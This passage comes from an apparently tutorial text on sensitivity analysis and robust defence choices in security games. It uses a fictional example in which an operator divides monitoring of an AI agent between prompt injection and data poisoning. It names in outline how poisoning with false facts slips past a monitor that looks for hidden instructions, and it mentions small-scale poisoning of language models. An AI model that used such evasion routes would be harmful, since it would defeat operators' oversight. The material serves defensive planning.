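*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) applies the Bayesian approach to a machine-learning defence. The defender runs a classifier that labels incoming items, such as emails or card payments, as attacks or legitimate. The defender may face several types of attacker, each with its own gains, and each type designs its items accordingly. Flagging more items stops more attacks but also raises more false alarms, which annoy legitimate customers and cause the defender a loss.

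The number of possible classifiers is astronomical, but Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender needs only one number per type of attacker, the most that type should be able to earn. Suppose an item earns the attacker U if it gets through and costs the attacker D if the defender flags it. If the defender flags it with probability π, the attacker expects (1 − π)U − πD. To keep this at or below a limit G, the defender needs

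π ≥ (U − G) / (U + D)

The defender calculates this for every type and uses the highest result, or zero if none is positive. It then chooses the limits that best balance losses from attacks against false alarms.

One example applies the method to 284,807 real card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. A fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing otherwise, so the formula reduces to π ≥ 1 − G/U. When false alarms cost little, the defence flags a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9. When they cost roughly 12 times as much, the probability drops to about 0.1. The formula implies that a fraudster can earn about €70 per attempt against the first defence and about €630 against the second.

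This work partly answers the complaint that priors are not based on data. Given labelled examples of past attacks and legitimate items, the defender can find the limits without knowing how common each type is. As the number of examples grows, the chance of finding an exactly optimal defence approaches 1 exponentially fast, although the theorem does not give the rate. The defender must still know what each type would gain from each item. The card example also has only one type of attacker, so it does not test how well the method handles uncertainty about who is attacking.

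This game is zero-sum except for the false alarms, so it has no jump like the one in the worked example, where the operator loses three times what the attacker gains from a successful poisoning.

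## How to run and report a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs cause the uncertainty in a model's result. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from an uncertainty analysis, which shows how uncertain the result is. They recommend doing both, because if the result barely varies, it hardly matters which input causes most of the variation.

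For a security game, the work has four steps:

1. List every input with its estimate, range, source and date.
2. Choose the outputs to watch: the recommended defence, the attacker's choice, the defender's expected loss or the regret.
3. Vary the inputs, separately and together.
4. Report the input values at which a conclusion changes.

A sensitivity analysis that tracks only one output can mislead. In the worked example, a $100 error in the estimated cost of poisoning barely changes the recommended split but can more than double the operator's loss.

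Suppose the operator has repeated its tests with 400 cases per attack, had people check every verdict, and found the same success rates as before. Its list of inputs might look like this, again with fictional numbers, and costs in thousands of dollars.

| Input | Estimate | Range | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability of prompt injection, unmonitored | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 400 test cases | September 2026 |
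| Success probability of poisoning, unmonitored | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 400 test cases | September 2026 |
| Cost of prompt injection | 5 | 3 to 7 | Staff estimate | October 2026 |
| Cost of poisoning | 2 | 1 to 3 | Staff estimate | October 2026 |

The attacker's gains and the operator's losses stay at their original values unless stated otherwise.

### Re-solving the game or holding the defence fixed

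Modelers often confuse two ways of varying an input. One is to re-solve the game for each value, which shows what the operator would have chosen had it known that value. The other is to hold the defence fixed and let only the attacker respond, which shows what happens if the operator has already chosen and its estimate was wrong.

| True cost of poisoning | Best split, re-solved | Loss, re-solved | Loss with x fixed at 0.617 | Regret |
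|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 16.0 | 37.0 | 21.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.608 | 15.7 | 37.0 | 21.3 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.625 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.633 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 0.7 |

The losses with x fixed show that the cost of poisoning matters if the operator has to set the split before learning that cost. An operator who saw only the re-solved losses would miss this, because they hardly change with the cost and assume that the operator learns it first.

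Re-solving is still useful for planning, for example to see how the best split will change as attack costs fall. But to measure the risk of a defence already in place, the modeler needs the fixed-defence calculation, and it has to let the attacker respond to each change in cost. If the modeler changed the cost but kept the attacker on prompt injection, the loss would be 15.3 in every row.

*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) combines the two calculations. The defender lists the attacker preferences and beliefs it considers plausible, solves the game for each combination, and compares the results with the defence it has chosen. The defence is robust if no other plausible combination would significantly change the expected utilities.

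### The margin

The margin is how far the attacker's payoffs can be misjudged before its best response changes, for a given defence. In the worked example, it is the attacker's payoff from prompt injection minus its payoff from poisoning:

margin = [40(1 − x) − 5] − [20x − 2] = 37 − 60x

| Share x | Margin | Loss if the estimates are right | Loss if the attacker switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.617 | 0 | 15.3 | 37.0 |
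| 0.600 | 1 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.583 | 2 | 16.7 | 35.0 |
| 0.550 | 4 | 18.0 | 33.0 |
| 0.500 | 7 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

A margin of $4,000 covers an error of up to $4,000 in either cost, or errors in opposite directions of up to $2,000 in each. Each extra $1,000 of margin raises the operator's expected loss by about $670.

The equilibrium has zero margin because it lies at the point where the attacker is about to switch. Better estimates would move that point but leave the margin at zero. A report that gives only "x = 0.617, expected loss 15.3" omits the most important fact about that defence, that the smallest error in the wrong direction costs the operator another $21,700. Adding a few rows of the margin table takes little space and shows what some protection against error would cost.

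The margin can be positive when the best commitment is a pure strategy. The report should give the margin in that case too, because a reader cannot tell from the equilibrium alone whether it is large or zero.

### Break-even values

A margin is in units of payoff, which are hard to compare with a test result. A break-even value is the value of an input at which a player's best choice changes. It gives the same information as a margin, but in the units of the input. The table gives the values at which the attacker would switch to poisoning if all other inputs matched their estimates.

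| Input | Range | Break-even at x = 0.600 | Break-even at x = 0.550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability of prompt injection | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.311 |
| Success probability of poisoning | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.217 | 0.273 |
| Cost of prompt injection | 3 to 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Cost of poisoning | 1 to 3 | 1 | None |

At x = 0.600, all four break-even values are within the ranges, so any one of the errors could make the attacker switch. At x = 0.550, no break-even value is within its range. The cost of poisoning has no break-even value there because the attacker would stay with prompt injection even if poisoning were free.

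One input can have several break-even values. Suppose the operator is unsure of the attacker's gain from a success, which the example sets at 100 for both routes. At x = 0.550, the attacker uses prompt injection if the gain is above about 43. Between about 18 and 43 it switches to poisoning, because the lower cost matters more when there is less to gain, and the operator's loss rises from 18.0 to 33.0. Below about 18 the attacker does not attack. An operator who tested only gains of 100 and 10 would see the loss fall from 18.0 to zero and miss the rise to 33.0 in between.

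With two uncertain inputs, the break-even values form lines on a map. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) draws such a map for a game in which a defender can pay to secure facilities. It divides all possible pairs of attack cost and defence cost into regions with different kinds of equilibrium. The defender has a break-even value of its own, since securing a facility is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack on it exceeds

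cost of securing it / extra damage if the attacker disables it

If securing a facility costs 10 and an attack on it does 100 of damage, the break-even probability of attack is 10%. In equilibrium, the attacker never targets the facility more often than this, because the defender would then always secure it.

At some break-even values, a game gains or loses a type of solution. In *Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (2019), all the pure-strategy equilibria disappear once the attacker's cost of being captured passes a threshold, which is 0.5 with the paper's other inputs. A modeler who estimates this cost at 0.45 should report how close the estimate is to the threshold.

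### Why varying one input at a time misses combinations

The break-even table for x = 0.550 changes only one input at a time, so its results are less reassuring than they look. Moving each input to the worse end of its range reduces the margin of 4 as follows.

| Error | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection costs 7, not 5 | −2.00 |
| Poisoning costs 1, not 2 | −1.00 |
| Prompt injection succeeds with probability 0.35, not 0.40 | −2.25 |
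| Poisoning succeeds with probability 0.24, not 0.20 | −2.20 |
| All four | −7.45 |

No single error makes the attacker switch attacks. With one error, the operator loses at most 20.3, when prompt injection succeeds with probability 0.45. But any two of the three larger errors are enough to make the attacker switch. If both success probabilities are at the worse end of their ranges, the attacker chooses poisoning and the operator loses 39.6.

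This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Saltelli and colleagues explain that varying one input at a time is adequate only for a linear model, in which interactions cannot occur. For a fixed split, the margin is linear in the four inputs, so the operator can safely add up the changes in the table. The loss is not linear, because it jumps when the attacker switches. An operator who wants to vary one input at a time should therefore watch the margin rather than the loss.

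Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture these combinations as a cube with the estimates at its centre. Every combination the method tests lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten. The method covers even less than this, because it samples only a few lines through the ball.

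Saltelli and colleagues looked at how often researchers make the mistake of varying one input at a time in a nonlinear model. They took highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas, from medicine to economics, and kept 280 that contained a relevant analysis. They found the mistake in 57 of these. In another 125, either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear.

| Treatment of the unclear papers | Share of papers with a flawed analysis |
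|---|---|
| Count them as flawed | 65% |
| Leave them out | 37% |
| Count them as sound | 20% |

The headline figure depends heavily on one judgement about unclear papers, and Saltelli and colleagues deserve credit for printing all three versions. They counted flawed methods rather than wrong conclusions, so some of the 57 papers may still have reached the right answer. But these were among the most cited papers in their fields, and other researchers probably copied their methods.

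Varying one input at a time remains popular partly because the results are easy to interpret, since any change in the result must come from the one input that changed. Another reason, according to Saltelli and colleagues, is that varying all the inputs together can produce a wider range of results than the client wants, which tempts modelers to narrow the input ranges until the answer looks more definite. That temptation is a good reason to publish the source of every input range as well as the source of every estimate.

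### Sampling all the inputs together

The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation that varies every input at once. For a fixed-defence analysis, each draw requires computing only the attacker's best response to the chosen split. The worked example is small enough to solve exactly. The table assumes that the four errors are independent and that every value within a range is equally likely.

| Share x | Margin | Draws in which the attacker switches to poisoning | Highest loss in any draw |
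|---|---|---|---|
| 0.617 | 0 | 50% | 44.4 |
| 0.600 | 1 | 33% | 43.2 |
| 0.583 | 2 | 19% | 42.0 |
| 0.550 | 4 | 3.6% | 39.6 |
| 0.500 | 7 | Under 0.01% | 36.0 |

The split of 0.583 was safe when only the costs were uncertain, but it fails in almost a fifth of draws when the success probabilities vary too. These percentages depend on the assumed distributions. If values near the middle of each range are more likely than values at the ends, the attacker switches less often at every positive margin.

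Sampling also reveals mistakes in the model itself. Saltelli and colleagues note that modelers who vary all the inputs together usually discover an error, because some combination of values makes the model crash or produce nonsense.

#### Which input to research first

Variance-based indices, often called Sobol indices, divide the variation in the sampled results among the inputs. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

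Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output. To calculate it, fix Xᵢ at one value, average the output over all the other inputs, and repeat for other values of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. It is also the share of the variance that learning the true value of Xᵢ would remove on average.

A total-order index also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the operator knew every input except Xᵢ. The table gives the indices for x = 0.550, first with the margin as the output and then with the attacker's choice (1 if it switches to poisoning, 0 otherwise).

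| Input | Margin, first-order | Attacker's choice, first-order | Attacker's choice, total-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability of prompt injection | 34% | 7% | 71% |
| Success probability of poisoning | 32% | 7% | 71% |
| Cost of prompt injection | 27% | 6% | 67% |
| Cost of poisoning | 7% | 2% | 38% |
| Sum | 100% | 22% | Over 100% |

The first-order indices for the margin add up to 100% because the inputs don't interact in their effect on it. For the attacker's choice, they add up to 22%. The other 78% comes from interactions, since the attacker switches only when several errors coincide. The total-order indices for the choice add up to more than 100% because each interaction is counted once for every input involved in it.

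The total-order indices show that three of the four inputs matter a great deal to the attacker's choice, and that the fourth, the cost of poisoning, matters rather less. An operator who looked only at the first-order indices might conclude that no input is worth researching. The rankings also depend on the range given to each input. With a range three times as wide, the cost of poisoning would have looked far more important.

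### Inputs that move together

The 3.6% figure is valid only if the four errors are independent, but a single event can change several inputs. A new tool that writes convincing poisoned documents would both lower the cost of poisoning and raise its success probability. A model update that makes prompt injection less likely to succeed would probably also raise its cost, because attackers would need to do more work.

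The table shows how much such links matter at x = 0.550. The ranges are unchanged, and linked inputs vary in strict proportion to each other.

| Links between the errors | Draws in which the attacker switches |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Poisoning gets cheaper as it becomes more likely to succeed | 5.9% |
| The same link for poisoning, and separately for prompt injection | 10.9% |
| One tool makes both attacks cheaper and more likely to succeed | 0% |

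Linking the cost and success probability of each attack triples the chance that the attacker switches, even though the ranges stay the same. But if one tool helps with both attacks equally, the errors largely cancel out and the attacker never switches. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the chance of a switch, so the operator has to consider what would cause each error.

Correlation also complicates the Sobol indices, because the usual way of dividing up the variance assumes independent inputs. A simple solution is to treat the cause of the correlation as the input. The operator draws the quality of the attacker's tools and calculates both the cost and the success probability from it, instead of drawing the two separately. Saltelli and colleagues say a good method should be able to treat a group of inputs as a single input.

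### A game sampled 10,000 times

Omego, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a paper they have since revised, sampled the inputs of a security game and counted how often each kind of equilibrium appeared. In their game, a company can hide its confidential messages inside ordinary images, a technique known as steganography, and an adversary can search the company's traffic for them. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The company hides its messages with probability

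q = 1 − adversary's search cost / adversary's gain from a leak

and, as in the vehicle-network game, the adversary's probability of searching, p, depends only on the other side's gains and losses.

The simulation makes 10,000 draws, in which the company's loss from a leak, for example, ranges from £150,000 to £900,000. Omego and colleagues report that at least one player mixed in many of the draws, but both mixed comparatively rarely. In much of the range, then, at least one player's probability was 0 or 1. A modeler who reported only one mixed equilibrium would mislead readers about how the game usually turns out.

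The count of draws with at least one player mixing is also misleading. When a formula gives a probability below 0 or above 1, the program sets it to 0 or 1 but leaves the other player's probability alone. Suppose searching costs the adversary more than it could gain. The formula for q then gives a negative value, which the program changes to 0, but p, the adversary's probability of searching, may still be 0.6. It should be 0, because an adversary who cannot profit would never search. If one player always does the same thing, the other mixes only in an exact tie, which has probability zero when the inputs are drawn from continuous ranges. The draws in which only one player appears to mix therefore have pure equilibria, and the program reports them incorrectly.

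The paper's baseline has this problem. Searching costs the adversary £30,000 and a leak is worth about £250,000, so in money the attack is clearly profitable. But the model converts money into utility, using one function that flattens as gains grow and another that steepens as costs grow. With the gain weighted as in the simulation, the cost becomes about 4.7 and the gain about 1.3. Omego and colleagues argue that the conversion preserves which of the two is larger because both functions are increasing, but that would follow only if gains and costs used the same function.

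Because q is stuck at 0, small changes to the inputs don't affect it. Omego and colleagues acknowledge this, and their chart of small changes covers only p. A large enough change, or a different conversion, could still move q well above 0, so zero sensitivity doesn't mean the recommendation is reliable.

They also rank the inputs by how strongly each correlates with p and q, and conclude that how steeply losses and costs grow often matters more than how large they are. The chosen ranges may explain much of this result. The exponent that controls how steeply the loss from a leak grows ranges from 1.2 to 2.0. For a loss of £500,000, going from the lowest exponent to the highest multiplies the converted loss by about 36,000, while the loss in pounds varies only sixfold.

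The analysis re-solves the game for every draw, so it shows how the equilibrium varies with the inputs, but not what would happen to a company that had fixed its own q based on a wrong estimate.

### A reporting template

A report should let a reader check the inputs, see where the conclusion changes and repeat the calculation. The right-hand column shows the template filled in for an operator considering x = 0.550.

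| Item | Entry for the worked example |
|---|---|
| 1. Decision and date | How to divide one unit of monitoring between two routes, October 2026, for the version of the agent now in use |
| 2. Players and order of moves | One attacker sees the split, then uses one route or neither |
| 3. Inputs | Estimate, range, source and date of each, as in the first table of this section; gains and losses fixed |
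| 4. Inputs that move together | The cost and success probability of each attack |
| 5. Exact equilibrium | x = 0.617, expected loss 15.3, margin 0 |
| 6. Proposed defence | x = 0.550, expected loss 18.0, margin 4 |
| 7. Loss if the attacker switches | 33.0 at the estimates, up to 39.6 within the ranges |
| 8. Break-even values | Prompt injection: success probability 0.31 or cost 9. Poisoning: success probability 0.27. Attacker's gain: 43 |
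| 9. Joint sampling, defence held fixed | Attacker switches in 3.6% of draws if errors are independent, 10.9% if each attack's cost and success probability are linked; all values in a range equally likely |
| 10. Left out | Other routes, attacks on both routes at once, attackers with other aims |
| 11. When to repeat the analysis | After a model update, a newly published attack or a change in how accounts are issued |

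Items 5 and 6 belong next to each other. They show that the margin adds 2.7 to the expected loss, and the person approving the defence can judge whether that is acceptable. If the operator used simulation, it should also publish the code, the random seed and the distribution of every input. Omego and colleagues give their seed, but they describe their sampling as independent in one place and in another as a Latin hypercube, which spreads the draws evenly over each range.

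### Errors that no range of inputs reveals

All these methods vary the numbers in a model but keep its structure fixed. If the structure is wrong, even a thorough analysis can make an unstable conclusion look stable. At x = 0.550, the model predicts that the attacker will earn 13 from prompt injection or 9 from poisoning, and that the operator will lose 18.0. Three kinds of structural error would make that prediction wrong.

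**A missing attack route.** Suppose the attacker can also tamper with one of the software tools the agent uses, and nobody monitors this route. The attack costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.3. If it succeeds, the attacker gains 100 and the operator loses 200. The attacker expects to earn 25, so it ignores both routes in the model, and the operator's expected loss is 60. The margin of 4 doesn't reflect this risk because it compares only prompt injection with poisoning.

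**The modeler may assume the wrong attacker objective.** The attacker might be a competitor who values each dollar of damage to the operator as a dollar of gain. A successful poisoning is then worth 300 to the attacker, and its expected payoff from that route rises from 9 to 31. It chooses poisoning, and the operator loses 33.0. Varying the gain while keeping it equal for both routes would not have revealed this danger, because raising a shared gain only increases the margin.

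**A defence may not work as modeled.** The model assumes that monitoring reduces poisoning's success probability in proportion to monitoring's share. Suppose the monitoring checks for hidden instructions, but the poisoned documents contain only false facts. Poisoning then succeeds with probability 0.2 whatever the split. The attacker earns 18 from it, more than from prompt injection, and the operator loses 60. This error is in the formula that connects monitoring to success, so only a poisoning test with the monitoring switched on would expose it.

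## Choosing a defence when the estimates are poor

A sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate, but the operator still has to choose a defence, usually before anyone can improve that estimate. How much a poor estimate matters depends on the decision. An operator can misjudge whether attackers will give up and still buy nearly the right protection. It can also pay for research that would not have changed its choice, whatever it found.

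### Spending on discovery and repair

The defender in Majumdar and Chavan's game pays for testing and incident response before the attacker acts. Testing finds a weakness before an attacker exploits it, and incident response ends a break-in that testing failed to prevent. The attacker sees what the defender has bought, then decides how much effort to put into finding the weakness before the defender does.

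| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their experiment |
|---|---|---|
| m | Discovery rate, the speed at which the defender finds the weakness | 1 before any extra spending |
| u | Repair rate; a break-in lasts 1/u on average | 1 before any extra spending |
| r | Attacker's productivity, its discovery rate per unit of effort | 1 |
| v | Attacker's gain per unit of time inside the system | 4 |
| c | Attack cost per unit of effort | 0.125 to 8 |
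| L | Defender's loss per unit of time the attacker is inside | 8 |

An attacker who spends effort a searches at a rate of ra, so it finds the weakness first with probability ra / (ra + m). It then has the use of the system for an average time of 1/u, which is worth v/u. Its expected payoff is

(v/u) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

A very small effort succeeds with a probability of about ra/m, so it earns about vra/(mu) and costs ca. Each further unit of effort earns less than the one before, so if the first bit of effort does not pay, no amount will. The attacker therefore stays away when

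mu ≥ vr / c

Doubling either rate, m or u, halves what an attacker can earn from a small effort. With v = 4, r = 1 and c = 1, the product mu starts at 1 and must reach at least 4 to reduce the probability of a compromise to zero. Below that threshold, the probability is 1 − √(mu × c / (vr)), which is 50% if the defender spends nothing extra.

Deterrence may cost more than it saves. The defender wants to minimise the sum of spending and expected damage, and Majumdar and Chavan show that deterrence does this if a unit of discovery costs no more than Lc/(2vr), where c is the attack cost. Deterrence can also be the best choice if repair is very cheap. In their experiment on attack costs, a unit of discovery costs 0.6 and a unit of repair costs 1.2. Lc/(2vr) equals c in this experiment, so deterrence becomes the best choice once the attack cost reaches 0.6.

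The paper reports how the best investment changes as c rises. The table's rows for 0.5, 1 and 2 come from the paper's formulas, as do the entries the paper does not print.

| Attack cost, c | Best extra investment | m | u | Compromise probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Repair only | 1 | 2.40 | 73% | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | Both | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 3.71 |
| 0.5 | Both | 2.82 | 1.97 | 17% | 2.93 |
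| 0.6 | Both, enough to deter | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0 | 2.58 |
| 1 | Both, enough to deter | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.59 |
| 2 | Discovery only, enough to deter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 or more | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the attack cost is very low, the defender does best to spend only on ending break-ins sooner. At c = 0.125, this lowers the total cost to 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can buy only discovery. As the attack cost rises, the best discovery rate first rises and then falls. If the attack cost is falling from a high level, the defender should therefore buy more testing at first and less later.

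Counting break-ins can hide the benefit of repair. At c = 0.25, a defender who can buy only discovery has the same 58% compromise probability as one who buys both, but its expected time under compromise is 0.58 rather than 0.25. More generally, as long as the defender buys both and attacks continue, cheaper repair leads it to buy more repair and less discovery. The compromise probability stays the same, but the break-ins get shorter.

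Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters illustrative rather than calibrated to data on attacks, so the pattern is worth more than the particular thresholds.

### A wrong forecast and a nearly right purchase

Majumdar and Chavan's experiments assume that the defender knows c, but their formulas can also show what happens when the defender is wrong about it. Suppose the defender believes that c is 1 and spends 1.59 on the cheapest deterrent, with m = 2.83 and u = 1.41. The next two tables are not from the paper, but they use its formulas and parameters.

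| True attack cost | Compromise probability | Total cost, planned for c = 1 | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 4.42 | 3.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 3.25 | 2.93 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2.19 | 1.99 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.59 | 0 | 1.59 |

If c is really 0.5, the forecast of no attacks was badly wrong, because the attacker succeeds 29% of the time. But the total cost is only 11% above the lowest possible. The defender would have lost 5.17 with no extra spending, so its purchase still achieved 86% of the available saving.

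The loss rises gradually because this attacker chooses how hard to try, and tries slightly harder when the attack cost falls slightly. In the worked example, the loss jumps because the attacker switches routes. Majumdar and Chavan's defender would face a similar jump if the attacker could switch to a second, more damaging weakness.

Overestimating the threat can also be expensive. If c is really 2, the defender has spent 1.59 when 0.60 would have deterred the attacker. That regret of 0.99 is three times the regret when c is half the estimate instead of double.

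A defender who thinks that c is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 can do better than planning for either value.

| Plan | m | u | Total if c = 1 | Total if c = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For c = 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 3.25 | 2.42 |
| For c = 0.5 | 2.82 | 1.97 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.59 |
| For the average, c = 0.75 | 3.27 | 1.63 | 2.12 | 3.02 | 2.57 |
| For both possibilities | 2.32 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 3.02 | 2.34 |
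| Learn c first | | | 1.59 | 2.93 | 2.26 |

Planning for the average is worse than planning for c = 1, because it buys more discovery than needed if c is 1 and still does not deter the attacker if c is 0.5. The best plan for both possibilities keeps mu at 4, just enough to deter the attacker if c is 1, but shifts money from discovery to repair. This plan costs 0.07 more than the cheapest deterrent, but saves 0.23 if deterrence fails, because the break-ins are shorter.

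### What a better estimate is worth

The value of information is the reduction in expected loss from learning an input's true value before choosing a defence. In the last table it is 0.08, the difference between 2.34 and 2.26. Planning for both possibilities instead of the average reduces expected loss by 0.23, about three times as much.

The difference is larger in the worked example. Suppose poisoning costs the attacker either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the operator's other estimates are correct.

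- If the operator plans for the average cost of 2, it sets x = 0.617. The attacker chooses poisoning if it costs 1 and prompt injection if it costs 3, so the operator loses either 37.0 or 15.3, an average of 26.2.
- If the operator plans for both costs, it sets x = 0.600. The attacker uses prompt injection in either case and the operator loses 16.0.
- If the operator learns the cost first, it sets x = 0.600 or x = 0.633 and loses 16.0 or 14.7, an average of 15.3.

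Accounting for the uncertainty saves about $10,200 per attack, and removing it through research saves another $670. If the research costs $20,000, the operator would have to expect about 30 attacks for it to pay for itself.

Research can also be wrong. Suppose a consultant who identifies the right cost 80% of the time reports that poisoning costs 3, which leaves a 20% chance that it costs 1. If the operator moves to x = 0.633 in response, its expected loss is 0.8 × 14.7 + 0.2 × 38.0 = 19.3, which is worse than the 16.0 from staying at 0.600. The operator should ignore the report, so the report has no value. The advice would be worth following only if the consultant were right more than 94% of the time.

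#### When research is worth more than caution

Caution works well here because the best splits for the two costs, 0.600 and 0.633, are close together, but it works badly when the possibilities call for very different defences. Suppose the costs are 5 and 2 as before, but the attacker can use only one route and the operator doesn't know which.

As before, a split of x = 0.875 deters prompt injection, a split of x = 0.1 deters poisoning, and no split deters both. The best split without more information is x = 0.1, which gives an average loss of 18.0.

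| | Poisoning costs 1 or 3 | Attacker has one unknown route |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the uncertainty, x = 0.617 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Best plan that allows for it | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| Research that is right 80% of the time | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| Learn the truth first | 15.3 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, planning for both possibilities reduces the loss by 8.2, and learning the truth reduces it by another 18.0. Even unreliable research halves the loss. An operator should therefore work out the best defence for each answer the research could give before paying for it. If one defence does nearly as well as the best in every case, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

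### Rules and their limits

An operator should usually prefer a defence that performs acceptably across the whole range of estimates to one that is best for a single estimate. In both games, the better plan did slightly worse at the most favourable value but much better at the unfavourable one. This rule doesn't help when every defence does badly somewhere in the range, as with the unknown route. It also assumes a realistic range, which has to include the possibility that nobody attacks.

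Claims of deterrence deserve the most suspicion. In Majumdar and Chavan's game they depend on vr/c, which combines three numbers the defender can only infer. Doubling the attacker's gain has the same effect as halving its cost. The lowest-cost deterrent has no margin, so it fails if the defender overestimates c at all. A claim of deterrence is safer when the estimate of c is far above the threshold. If the defender's best estimate of c is 16, the starting rates of 1 deter the attacker even if that estimate is four times too high. A report that predicts deterrence should include the factor by which attack cost could be overestimated before the prediction fails.

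Research money should go first to the input that could change the choice, which is not always the least certain one. In the worked example, a better estimate of the operator's loss from poisoning would not change the best split unless it lowered the figure from 300 to about 124. But the input that matters most may be one that nobody can measure, such as how much the attacker values a success.

Finally, the decision needs a date or an event that reopens it. A break-even value and a rate of change together give a date. If a cost is now c, halves every h months and has a break-even value of b, it reaches that value after

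h × log₂(c / b) months

With x = 0.600, the attacker switches to poisoning if its cost falls from 2 to below 1. If that cost halves every 12 months and nothing else changes, the operator has a year before the switch. A deterrent without a margin starts to fail as soon as the attack cost falls. If c starts at 1 and halves every year, the compromise probability under the 1.59 plan is 8% after three months and 16% after six. A newly published attack can bring these dates forward. Majumdar and Chavan suggest extending their model to a repeated game, in which the defender learns about attack costs from its own testing and adjusts its spending.

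### When a defence does harm

Monitoring in the worked example has no side effects, but many real defences make a system worse at its ordinary job. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) studies adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual defence is to train the classifier on such examples as well. In one set of published results for an image classifier, this reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

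The defended classifier gives up some accuracy on every ordinary image and gains some on every attacked one. If a share ρ of the images are attacks, and the two changes in accuracy are Δacc and Δrob, the defence breaks even when

(1 − ρ) × Δacc = ρ × Δrob, so ρ = Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

Samsinger and colleagues put this break-even share at about 17% for that classifier. It was about 10% for a family of defences from another paper. Within that family, a mild version was best for shares between about 10% and 30%, and a stronger version was best above 30%. Two other versions were never best.

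According to Samsinger and colleagues, an attacker might realistically control no more than 1% of inputs. At that share, the first defence would misclassify about seven more images in every hundred than no defence. An operator who prepared for every share from 0% to 100% would still choose the defence, because without it accuracy could be about 40 points lower if every image were an attack. Preparing for this unrealistic worst case would therefore make the system less accurate on almost every day it runs.

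The rule also avoids the estimates that are hardest to make. If even the largest share an attacker could control is below the break-even share, the undefended classifier is better whatever the attacker's costs and gains. Those numbers matter only above the break-even share. There, an attack pays if its success probability exceeds

(cost per attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure)

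Samsinger and colleagues expect the cost of an attack to be close to zero, because computing is cheap and few attackers face punishment. They conclude that a rational attacker will nearly always attack, which is another reason not to rely on deterrence. They also dismiss the game's mixed equilibria as very unstable and unlikely to matter in practice.

Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the 17% figure, which assumes that misclassifying an attack does no more harm than misclassifying an ordinary image. If an error on an attack is ten times as harmful, the break-even share drops to about 2%. If the actual share is 1%, the defence is worthwhile when such an error is more than about 20 times as harmful. A photo library could safely leave the defence out, but a bank that checks identity documents might not be able to. The operator can estimate this ratio from its own records, so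 it is a good input to research first.

### Changing the system around the model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies do not need a classifier trained to resist attacks, because they can make attacks harder by changing the system around the model. They begin with a similar break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when z = Ap. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it does worse than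 the normal one.

If an error on an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their assumptions give

largest acceptable z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

| Cost of an error on an attack, k | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points |
| 100 | 48 points |

The initial recommendation against robust models therefore depends heavily on k = 1. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help recover it. They also note that the robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train, which the table does not include.

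Raff and colleagues rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge to decide where robust models are worthwhile. They say the values behind the ratings are their own judgment. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical in every case, partly because an attacker who must alter a lot of data has easier options. The finding that about 250 documents can poison language models of very different sizes weakens that argument for models trained on public text, but it matters less for a company that labels its own data.

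Their suggestions for changing the system are useful whatever one thinks of the ratings:

- Sign each training example and its label cryptographically, so that later tampering shows up.
- Require a credit card or a security key before anybody can query the model.
- Retrain the model regularly, so that an attack designed for the old version may stop working.
- Check a random sample of predictions carefully, which puts a ceiling on the share that are attacks.

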